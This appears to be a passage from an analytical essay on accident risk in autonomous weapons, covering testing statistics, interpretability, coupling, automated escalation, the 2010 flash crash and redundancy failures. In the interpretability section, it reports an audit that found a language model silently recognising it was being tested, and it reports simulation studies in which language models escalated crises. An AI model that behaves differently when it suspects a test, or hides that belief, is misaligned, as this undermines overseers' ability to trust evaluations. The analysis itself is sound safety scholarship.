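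Interactive complexity appears when the recogniser's output affects other parts of the system, which in turn affect the recogniser. A drone might turn towards something that looks like a target, and the new angle might raise the recogniser's confidence score. The drone might then send the location to other drones, whose reports look like independent confirmation. Parts whose workings people can inspect can also interact in this way, as a failing chip and a test message did at NORAD in 1980.

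*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents in partly automated systems for decades. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software. On that approach, placing a weapon on Perrow's chart requires knowing what its neural network's output can trigger, not just that it has one.

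Opacity does matter in another way, because engineers need to understand a mechanism to work out how it will behave in situations they have never tried. Without that understanding, they have to rely mainly on tests.

### How much testing can show

Suppose a weapon makes the wrong choice with probability *p* each time it meets a possible target, and testers run *n* independent trials. As with the nuclear incidents, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for large *n* falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the weapon fails fewer than about three times in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

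If the weapons meet *N* possible targets in service, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the failure rate per encounter. With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance is about 10 percent over 100,000 encounters and about 63 percent over a million.

Together, the two formulas show how hard it would be to prove a weapon safe by testing alone. For a 95 percent chance of no failures over *N* encounters, *p* has to be about 0.05/*N* or less. Demonstrating a rate that low with the same confidence takes roughly 60 failure-free trials for every encounter in service. A thousand munitions that each examine 100 objects would produce 100,000 encounters, requiring about six million failure-free trials. The real failure rate may be far lower than testing can establish.

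One objection is that nobody holds soldiers to such a standard. Scharre accepts that people also kill civilians and their own side by mistake, and sometimes commit atrocities. If soldiers in a certain role misidentified one target in 1,000, then 3,000 trials without an error would be enough to show that a weapon did no worse under the same conditions. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it is less reassuring about normal accidents, because soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of the same software may all make the same one.

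A computer can run millions of simulated trials, but a simulator contains only the situations that its programmers thought to include. The date-line failure shows why the variety of trials matters more than their number, since a single simulated crossing might have exposed a fault that any number of other flights would have missed. Real-world trials are slower. UNIDIR notes that by 2016 Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose their own targets.

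Changing the software can also invalidate earlier tests. After repairing conventional code, engineers can often argue that the repair affects only one module and that earlier tests of the others still count. But retraining a neural network may slightly change its output for every input, which strictly speaking makes it a new, untested weapon. An armed force that updates its models every few weeks to keep up with the enemy may never complete the number of trials given above for any single version.

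Mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many trials. By 2017, researchers at Stanford had already proved some properties of small neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so UNIDIR and Maas went too far when they wrote that nobody can formally prove how a machine learning system will behave. The Stanford proofs concerned quantities that are easy to express as numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. It is much harder to prove that a weapon will never attack a bus full of civilians, because nobody has an exact description of all the images that show such a bus.

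### An enemy who looks for the failure

The calculations assume that *p* stays the same from testing to combat, but in a war the enemy tries to raise it. If a weapon fails in one situation out of a million, an enemy who discovers that situation can create it repeatedly, and the average failure rate from the tests is then of little use for predicting how often the weapon will fail.

Maas describes how learned models can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misread them. Attackers can make them without privileged access to the training data or the network's internal logic, and the alteration can be invisible to people. UNIDIR lists cruder methods, including jamming, decoys, hacking and the use of civilians as shields. Testers should play the part of the enemy, but they will find only the tricks they think of.

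Operators need a weapon they can predict, but UNIDIR observes that a commander presumably does not want it to be too predictable, because the enemy could then learn to counter it. The commander may also prefer radio silence to a link that would let someone monitor the weapon and shut it down. Nuclear plant operators have no comparable reason to make their plant's behaviour hard to anticipate.

### What researchers can read inside a model

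UNIDIR in 2016 and Maas in 2018 both described interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model has learned by examining its internals, as in its infancy. The field has advanced a lot since then, though its leading researchers disagree about how much.

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the AI company Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the previous year its interpretability team had moved towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. There has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,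 posted in December 2025 by Smith and seven co-authors, had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

One reason for the change at Anthropic is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what happens inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining this internal activity. One language model turns another model's internal activity into a short text, and a separate model tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the idea that a text must contain real information about the activity to make this possible. Training does not directly reward the text for being true,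 so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

When they used the tool to audit Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in one, even a million trials without a failure may reveal little about how it behaves in service. The finding concerns a large language model. A small image recogniser in a munition is unlikely to be able to recognise a test, but software that helps staff to plan strikes or choose targets could be built on a model that can.

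Other researchers think neural networks are much easier to read than this suggests. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one large language model have a single main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2 percent of neurons interpretable. The results on image models may matter more for weapons. The last layer of an older image network was almost unreadable, but after some ordinary design changes, nearly every neuron in that layer was easy to interpret. If this holds up, makers of target recognisers could choose designs they can inspect. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

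Related studies give the idea some support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model seemed only to hide it. A repaired weapon may likewise still have a fault that its model no longer shows in tests.

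The optimists and the pessimists may both be right, because they are talking about different things. Knowing what each neuron responds to is like knowing what each valve in a chemical plant does. Perrow's theory is about how many such parts interact, which even a complete list of the parts doesn't predict. Better interpretability reduces opacity first. It reduces interactive complexity only if researchers can also follow how the parts combine, which Anthropic found hard.

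Even a good explanation may not satisfy everyone who has to rely on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares military AI with nuclear arms control. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and experts on both sides could check the measurements. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens, and that interpretability does not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

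They also review experiments in which language models played military and political leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. A 2025 study of 12 newer models reported similar results, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. These models are now well out of date, and they were tested in simulations rather than in a real chain of command. Still, the experiments show that a system whose behaviour usually looks moderate can make rare, extreme choices, which a short series of tests would probably miss.

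### Simple weapons in narrow settings

This does not make every autonomous weapon unpredictable. Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple ones may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings. Some autonomous weapons could probably already operate lawfully if their operators tightly restrict where and for how long they are used, for example against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present. The operators can then know what the weapon responds to and what it is likely to meet. As weapons become more complex, the number of possible interactions grows until nobody can check them all.

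Operators need to know both how a weapon will behave and what it will encounter. A land mine's mechanism is almost perfectly predictable, but the person who lays it cannot predict who will step on it, perhaps years later. A simple weapon that stays active for a long time or over a wide area can therefore cause unintended engagements without any interactive complexity.

Designers can also put a learned model inside simple limits. UNIDIR notes that makers of autonomous cars combined machine learning with handwritten rules and fail-safes, and a weapon could likewise have a fixed boundary, a time limit and a small supply of ammunition. Such limits work best when they do not depend on the model they are supposed to contain. A weapon can use a clock and a position sensor to end an attack regardless of the model's output, although an enemy may be able to jam or deceive the position sensor. A rule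 against firing near civilians does depend on the model, because the weapon needs it to identify the civilians, so the rule fails if the model misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier.

Armed forces will not always be satisfied with the most predictable weapons. UNIDIR expects that the capabilities they want will require machine learning, because fixed rules cannot handle enough situations. A munition that homes in on any radar is easy to understand, but it may strike a friendly one. Software that can tell friendly radars from enemy ones should make fewer such mistakes, but its operators will find it harder to foresee the mistakes that remain.

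## Whether these weapons are tightly coupled: speed, reach and the time left to stop them

If people cannot foresee every mistake an autonomous weapon will make, the harm depends on how much the weapon does before someone stops it. Perrow's second condition, tight coupling, matters because it leaves people little time to act between one failure and the next. Some weapons with no human in the loop are not tightly coupled.

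### Damage potential and four anti-radar weapons

Scharre separates the probability that a weapon fails from its damage potential, which is the harm it could do before a person corrects the failure or the weapon runs out of ammunition. Damage potential depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people puts civilians at greater risk than one that attacks only radars. The rest depends on how long people take to correct the failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach.

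Only the correction time and the speed of attack concern coupling as Perrow defined it. Ammunition and reach limit how far a failure can spread, and the hazard determines how bad each wrongful attack is. A slow bomber with a heavy load could therefore be extremely dangerous without being tightly coupled.

To show how much these factors matter, Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars: the existing HARM missile and Harpy munition, and two hypothetical drones. All four could use the same seeker and targeting software, and Scharre asks what would happen if that software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

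| Weapon | Time in the air | Who chooses the target | Wrongful attacks by one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | The operator, before launch | One at most |
| Harpy munition | More than 2.5 hours | The munition | One at most |
| Drone that needs approval | Many hours | A remote controller, for each strike | One, if the controller then refuses further strikes |
| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The drone | As many as its ammunition allows |

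The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one thing, but the Harpy has far more opportunity to find the wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that the fault produces a false target once in every 100 hours of flight. A HARM would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, and a Harpy about 2.5 percent. The real gap would probably be wider, because the HARM also searches a much smaller area. After a bad strike, the operators of either weapon can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

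The two drones differ only in whether a person approves each strike. The first drone radios the target's position to its controllers, perhaps with a picture, and waits for approval. If its first missile hits the wrong object, the controllers can refuse the next request. After the same mistake, the second drone goes on attacking, possibly across thousands of miles.

Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, but a drone that can return to base can also patrol before any fighting has begun. If it needs no approval to attack, its software could start the fighting. Scharre thinks governments might avoid such patrols in peacetime but finds them entirely plausible in a crisis, when a commander wants quick reactions and doesn't want to risk a pilot. The drone could then do serious harm by destroying a correctly identified enemy radar when nobody on its own side wanted a war.

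### When a supervisor can still stop the weapon

A simple calculation shows when supervision makes a difference. Suppose a weapon carries ammunition for *M* attacks and makes *r* attacks per minute, and that people need *T* minutes to notice the failure, decide to stop the weapon and transmit the order. If every attack during that time is wrongful, then:

**wrongful attacks before a halt = the smaller of *M* and *r* × *T***

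The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula and do not describe real weapons.

| Example | Ammunition (*M*) | Attacks per minute (*r*) | Minutes to halt (*T*) | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling drone with a working radio link | 6 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| The same drone after losing its link | 6 | 0.1 | No halt possible | 6 |
| Fast defensive system with an alert crew | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
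| The same system with a confused crew | 20 | 10 | 3 | 20 |

Supervision reduces the harm only if *T* is shorter than *M*/*r*, the time the weapon takes to use up its ammunition. That time is an hour for the drone and two minutes for the defensive system. A crew that needs three minutes to stop the defensive system would prevent none of the harm, even if it is formally on the loop. The formula understates the harm in one respect, because people often learn of a fault only from the first wrongful attack, and overstates it in another, because a faulty weapon may not find something to attack every time it is ready to fire.

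A faster radio link shortens only the last part of *T*. When a system is complex, people may spend most of that time working out what is wrong. After an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft, the astronauts and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings, even though the crew had heard a bang and felt a jolt. Interactive complexity therefore makes coupling tighter in practice, because people take longer to respond even though the machine runs no faster.

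Unlike the operators of a spacecraft or reactor, a weapon's crew can usually stop the attacks without diagnosing the fault. Scharre notes that the supervised autonomous weapons in use in 2016 were on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, who could physically disable them. A remote supervisor can only use software to stop the weapon. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) points out that a software "kill switch" works only if the communications link still functions and the weapon still responds to commands. An enemy who has hacked the weapon might both cause the wrongful attacks and block the order to stop them.

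### Two automated forces that react to each other

In a war, both sides may have automated weapons, and each side's actions then become inputs to the other's software. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another, after which governments might decide to widen the conflict.

Each side can test its weapons against a mock enemy but not against the enemy's actual software, because, as Scharre observes, competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. The two sides' systems therefore interact for the first time when their forces meet.

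Suppose that side A's weapons launch an average of *a* attacks for each attack they detect, and side B's launch *b*. After one full exchange, each original attack has led to *a* × *b* new ones, and after *n* exchanges the number is (*ab*)ⁿ. The fighting dies down without human intervention if *ab* is less than one, but grows until ammunition or targets run out if *ab* is more than one. Let *a* be 0.8, so that A's engineers see a restrained system that launches fewer attacks than it detects. If *b* is 1.5, *ab* is 1.2, and with ten seconds to an exchange the volume of fire increases about ninefold in two minutes. A's engineers can measure *a* in their tests, but whether the fighting grows also depends on *b*, which they don't know.

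Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways a state can escalate a conflict without meaning to. In accidental escalation, a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces leads the state to do something it never intended. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it is crossing a line the other side considers important. An autonomous weapon could cause accidental escalation by hitting the wrong target, and inadvertent escalation by hitting the type of target its commanders had specified.

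They also point out that there are no known accidental wars, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. This is evidence that states can suffer a mistaken attack without going to war. But in those cases people usually decided how to respond, and had at least some time to ask whether the other side had meant it. The record is therefore much weaker evidence about forces that respond automatically.

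### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In a well-documented case from financial markets, competing automated systems drove each other to an extreme. The staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it combined manual trading with several programs, some of which took price and time into account.

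High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid large holdings, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began selling them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the company's program sell even faster because its selling was tied to volume. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought, and the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

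At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied. According to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange, the E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

Many firms that traded individual shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Trades went through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. Rooney (2010) reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by three o'clock, and the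 exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators and researchers have disputed the cause of the crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre thinks the dispute suggests that the crash had several causes at once, as in a normal accident. Both explanations are worrying for automated weapons. If the trading programs interacted by chance, the automated weapons of two armed forces could do the same, and if somebody exploited the programs' predictable behaviour, an enemy would have good reason to try this with weapons.

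### Trading halts and the lack of a referee in war

American markets already had a rule for halting all trading when the crash happened, but the fall was not broad enough to trigger it. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, at first only for shares in the S&P 500. The pause began only after a trade at an extreme price had gone through, so a single erroneous trade could trigger it.

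The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, approved in 2012, under which exchanges prevent trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent. These measures have not prevented sudden price drops. On one day in August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual securities more than 1,000 times. But a halt stops the feedback loop before it can run for long.

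Scharre points out that in war "there is no arbiter" who can call a time-out. A financial exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules in advance. It can also stop all traders at the same instant, so nobody loses by pausing. An army that pauses alone may lose its weapons to an enemy that carries on. Armies also can't undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

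Several writers have used the crash to argue that automated forces could accidentally start a "flash war". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to interrupt, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar comparison. The analogy is good for the feedback loop but poor for the timing. A trading order arrives in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to cover 25 kilometres. Even if software decides to retaliate at once, people can sometimes call off the attack during the flight. The analogy fits best in cyber and electronic warfare, where an attack may arrive almost as soon as a machine has chosen it, and among weapons already within range of each other.

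An agreement made beforehand would be the nearest thing to a referee. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. It could not stop an exchange of fire that had already begun, but it might keep two patrols from meeting unexpectedly. Officers who already have a forum for discussing incidents may also be more willing to believe that one was an accident.

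### Speed and the pressure on leaders

Fast weapons can shorten the time governments have to decide, even if no automated exchange gets out of control. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied this effect for some years. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk, says that he examines arms races, deterrence and escalation in light of the possibility that autonomous weapons may act faster and may leave people with less control over battlefield decisions.

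The underlying idea is crisis stability, which dates from the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote an American government definition under which a weapon is destabilising if, in a crisis, it gives a side a strong reason to attack before taking the time to collect reliable information and think. The definition was about nuclear weapons, but they argue that autonomous conventional weapons create a similar danger.

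In Horowitz's account, leaders may fear losing a conventional war before they have time to make a reasoned decision. They may then hand authority to subordinates or machines in advance, or adopt plans to act on the first warning, which is especially dangerous where nuclear forces are involved. People in a hurry are also more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement. This time pressure is a form of tight coupling between governments, and it could arise even if every weapon worked perfectly.

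Horowitz also gives the opposing case. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation, so they have good reasons not to automate recklessly. Software that recognises a threat sooner could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz and two colleagues had argued in 2019 that automation, properly used, could provide more time in a crisis. Horowitz now says that there is no empirical evidence to decide between these views, at least for nuclear stability, and that militaries have only begun to adopt the technology. The mechanism the pessimists describe is plausible, but its strength is not yet known.

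### How loosely coupled weapons can be

Considered individually, many autonomous weapons fit Perrow's second condition, tight coupling, poorly because they have plenty of slack. At Three Mile Island, shutting down the reactor did not stop the accident, whereas a drone that has not clearly identified a target can circle, request instructions or fly home. A munition that destroys itself on impact cannot repeat an error.

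There is less time to stop these weapons when many of them operate together. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that, according to Altmann and Sauer, could make decisions collectively. If the members of an armed swarm pass targets to one another, one member's error can quickly spread to all of them. The risk is greater if they also run identical software. Stopping a weapon can also be dangerous. A ship's crew that switches off its defences because of one wrongful shot may be hit by the next real missile.

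The time limits and boundaries that can contain a learned model also add slack. So does a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make before a person renews its authority. In the formula, this limit replaces *M* with a smaller number. If the fast defensive system in the table had to stop after three attacks, it would make three wrongful attacks instead of 20 when its crew was confused. A time limit prevents a drone without a radio link from attacking indefinitely. These limits do not require anyone to notice the failure, and they can work when communications are down.

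A limit on attacks also helps when two automated forces, A and B, meet. If A's weapons may retaliate only twice without a person's approval, the exchange soon dies down or becomes one-sided, however B's weapons behave. A can set this limit without B's agreement or any knowledge of B's software, but it accepts the risk that B will keep firing.

Designers also have to decide what an uncrewed vehicle does when it loses contact with its controllers. Scharre describes three settings:

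- **Fail-safe:** it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself with jamming or other non-lethal means.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it follows the same rule for offensive attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting may be justified for some vehicles. But the setting lets vehicles respond automatically, so if both sides adopt it and each side's software misclassifies the other's manoeuvres as an attack, two patrolling vehicles that are allowed only to defend themselves could start fighting. A cap on the number of defensive shots would make the setting considerably safer.

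Slack is riskier in some roles than in others. At least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes by 2016, because a large salvo of missiles or rockets can arrive faster than people can approve each shot. For these systems, a strict limit on attacks could be fatal. Yet even the American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has a person confirm each target while software handles the aiming and keeps fire away from friendly aircraft. Scharre doubts that weapons aimed at people need full autonomy, because attackers on foot move too slowly for a short delay to matter much. Even under jamming, a controller in a nearby aircraft may be able to approve strikes over a short-range link that is hard to disrupt.

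Competition may remove this slack again. Altmann and Sauer expect operational speed to "reign supreme" in future uncrewed systems, because a weapon that does not wait for a human command has an advantage over one that does. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he acknowledged that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. A limit on time, area or number of attacks is technically easy to build into a weapon, but commanders can raise it or switch it off if they believe it will make them lose a battle.

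## Backups that fail together: redundancy and identical software

If one safeguard might fail, or a commander might switch it off, the obvious remedy is to add another. In high reliability theory, redundancy is one of the conditions of safety, and extra parts make a system safer when they fail for unrelated reasons. But Perrow and Sagan doubted that the parts of a complex system stay as separate as designers intend. In Greenland in 1968, for example, a backup nearly created the kind of false warning it was meant to prevent.

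### The bomber over Thule

In the 1960s the United States relied on a large radar at Thule Air Base, in north-western Greenland, for warning of Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they needed to know whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling above the base to watch the radar, in addition to about a dozen bombers it had in the air elsewhere. Hans Kristensen describes these flights in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (2004).

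On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha lost contact with the Thule radar, and when an official tried to call NORAD, that line was dead too. Two such breakdowns at once seemed too unlikely to be chance, so SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for take-off. The alert ended when the crew of a bomber flying over Thule made contact with the radar station. The officers' reasoning would have been sound if the lines had been independent, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a single failed switch in Colorado had cut both. AT&T had assured the government that these connections had redundant circuits, but it had never provided them.

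On 21 January 1968, a spare pilot on the Thule flight stowed some foam cushions over a heating vent. Hours later the crew were cold, and the same pilot opened a valve to draw more hot air from the engines. A heater fault let the air reach the cabin almost uncooled, and it set the cushions alight. The crew used up their fire extinguishers, lost electrical power and could not read their instruments through the smoke. Six of the seven ejected safely near the base. The co-pilot, who had given up an ejection seat during a rest period, died trying to leave through a hatch. The empty bomber flew on and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the crash scattered plutonium across miles of ice, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) recounts.

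Sagan gave the accident a chapter of *The Limits of Safety* because it could have looked like an attack to NORAD. NORAD had three sources of information about Thule: direct communication with the base, radio messages relayed by the bomber, and a "bomb alarm" that turned red if its sensor detected a nuclear flash. Designers could not yet guarantee that a bomb's conventional explosives would never set off a nuclear explosion if they detonated accidentally. A nuclear explosion near the base would have cut both communication links and turned the alarm red, just as a Soviet attack would have. If the bomber had instead crashed into the radar without a nuclear explosion, both links would have gone dead and NORAD might have suspected a conventional attack. It could then have learned otherwise only through an unreliable undersea cable. People in Washington might not have thought of an accident, because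 the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule.

None of this happened, and NORAD could also have checked its warning radars in Alaska and England. But a pilotless aircraft had come down within a few miles of the Thule radar and could plausibly have hit it. The accident was a near miss for a false warning, but not for nuclear war.

The next day SAC ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists dates the end of airborne alert to that day, but Kristensen records a Thule monitoring mission in 1969 that carried no nuclear weapons and avoided Greenland's airspace. SAC had kept the monitoring backup but removed the nuclear weapons, which were the most dangerous thing about it.

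### The arithmetic of shared failures

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Extra protection can introduce a new common-mode failure, lead people to assume that someone else will act, or encourage an organisation to take greater risks.

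The effect of a common cause is easy to calculate. Suppose a system has two parts, each fails with probability *p*, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is *p*². With *p* = 0.01, that is one in 10,000. Now suppose that a share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance becomes approximately:

**β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²**

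If β is 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent parts. Almost all of the total comes from the shared cause, even though nine failures in ten are still independent.

The table extends the calculation to three parts. Its last column instead follows Sagan's example of a jet aircraft, in which 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires and explosions, also destroy the other engines. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the aircraft can fly on any one engine.

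| Number of parts | All failures independent | 10 percent of failures have a shared cause | 40 percent of failures destroy the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.012 |

When parts can fail from a shared cause, adding a third makes hardly any difference. Keeping two parts and halving β would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.0006, so engineers gain more by separating the parts they have than by adding another. In the aircraft example, each extra engine adds its own chance of destroying the others, and three engines are more dangerous than one. Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. The bomber over Thule was like the third engine, because it was an extra source of information about the radar but could also destroy it.

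### People who know there is a backup

Unlike a backup engine, a guard can become less careful because another guard is on duty. Sagan calls this social shirking. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The procedures included several checks, but according to The American Scholar's review of the Damascus book, nobody checked the missiles, because everyone assumed somebody else would. The bomber flew 1,500 miles to Louisiana, and for 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew the weapons were missing.

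Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people offset a gain in safety by taking more risk. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, and the second was meant to seal the joint if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which built the boosters, worried about how the first ring would behave in the cold. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

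Other explanations of the Challenger disaster focus on pressure to launch, or on a culture at NASA that had gradually come to accept the risk. The managers' later statements support Sagan's explanation, though people under pressure to launch may also have welcomed a reason to trust the second ring. With autonomous weapons, overcompensation could lead a commander who trusts a drone's boundary, timer and off switch to send it closer to a town than any one of those safeguards would justify.

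In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan in the same journal, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not like independent components. He added that the problem arises wherever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. More people can still be worth having, for instance so that nobody handles nuclear material alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that such a system may backfire, but it cannot show how often real systems do.

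### A fleet with one flaw

Identical software brings β, the fraction of failures that redundant units share, close to its maximum for design faults. Scharre warns that if one autonomous weapon can fail in a certain way, others of its type may fail in the same way at the same time. In the worst case, which he calls "mass fratricide", large numbers of weapons would turn on their own side. The trigger could be hacking, an enemy trick, an unexpected environment or an ordinary software error.

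Suppose 1,000 soldiers face the same situation, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If they err independently, an average of one will attack the wrong target, and the chance that more than five will is about six in 10,000. If 1,000 copies of a weapon with the same average error rate receive identical inputs instead, usually none makes a mistake, but one time in 1,000 all of them do. The average is still one wrongful attack, so the soldiers and the weapons would appear equally safe in a test that measures only the average error rate.

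Real forces fall between these extremes. Weapons in different places receive different inputs, so a shared flaw need not appear everywhere at once. Soldiers may all act on the same false report or unlawful order, although any of them may notice that something is wrong and say so. A small fleet of F-22s had computer failures at the date line because of one shared flaw, and tankers with different computers led them home.

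Identical weapons are also poor at checking one another. If three drones voted on whether a vehicle was a military target, the vote would help if one had a cracked lens or a damaged sensor. But if they all use a recogniser that mistakes buses for troop carriers, they may well agree on the wrong answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes the general point that backups work well against physical wear because worn parts tend to fail independently, but that nobody can assume design faults will do the same.

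A uniform fleet lets engineers apply what they learn from testing one copy to all the others and correct every unit with one repair. However, a faulty update can reach every unit just as easily.

### Separately written programs

The natural remedy is to use different software. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the answer that the majority of the programs give. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile defence system.

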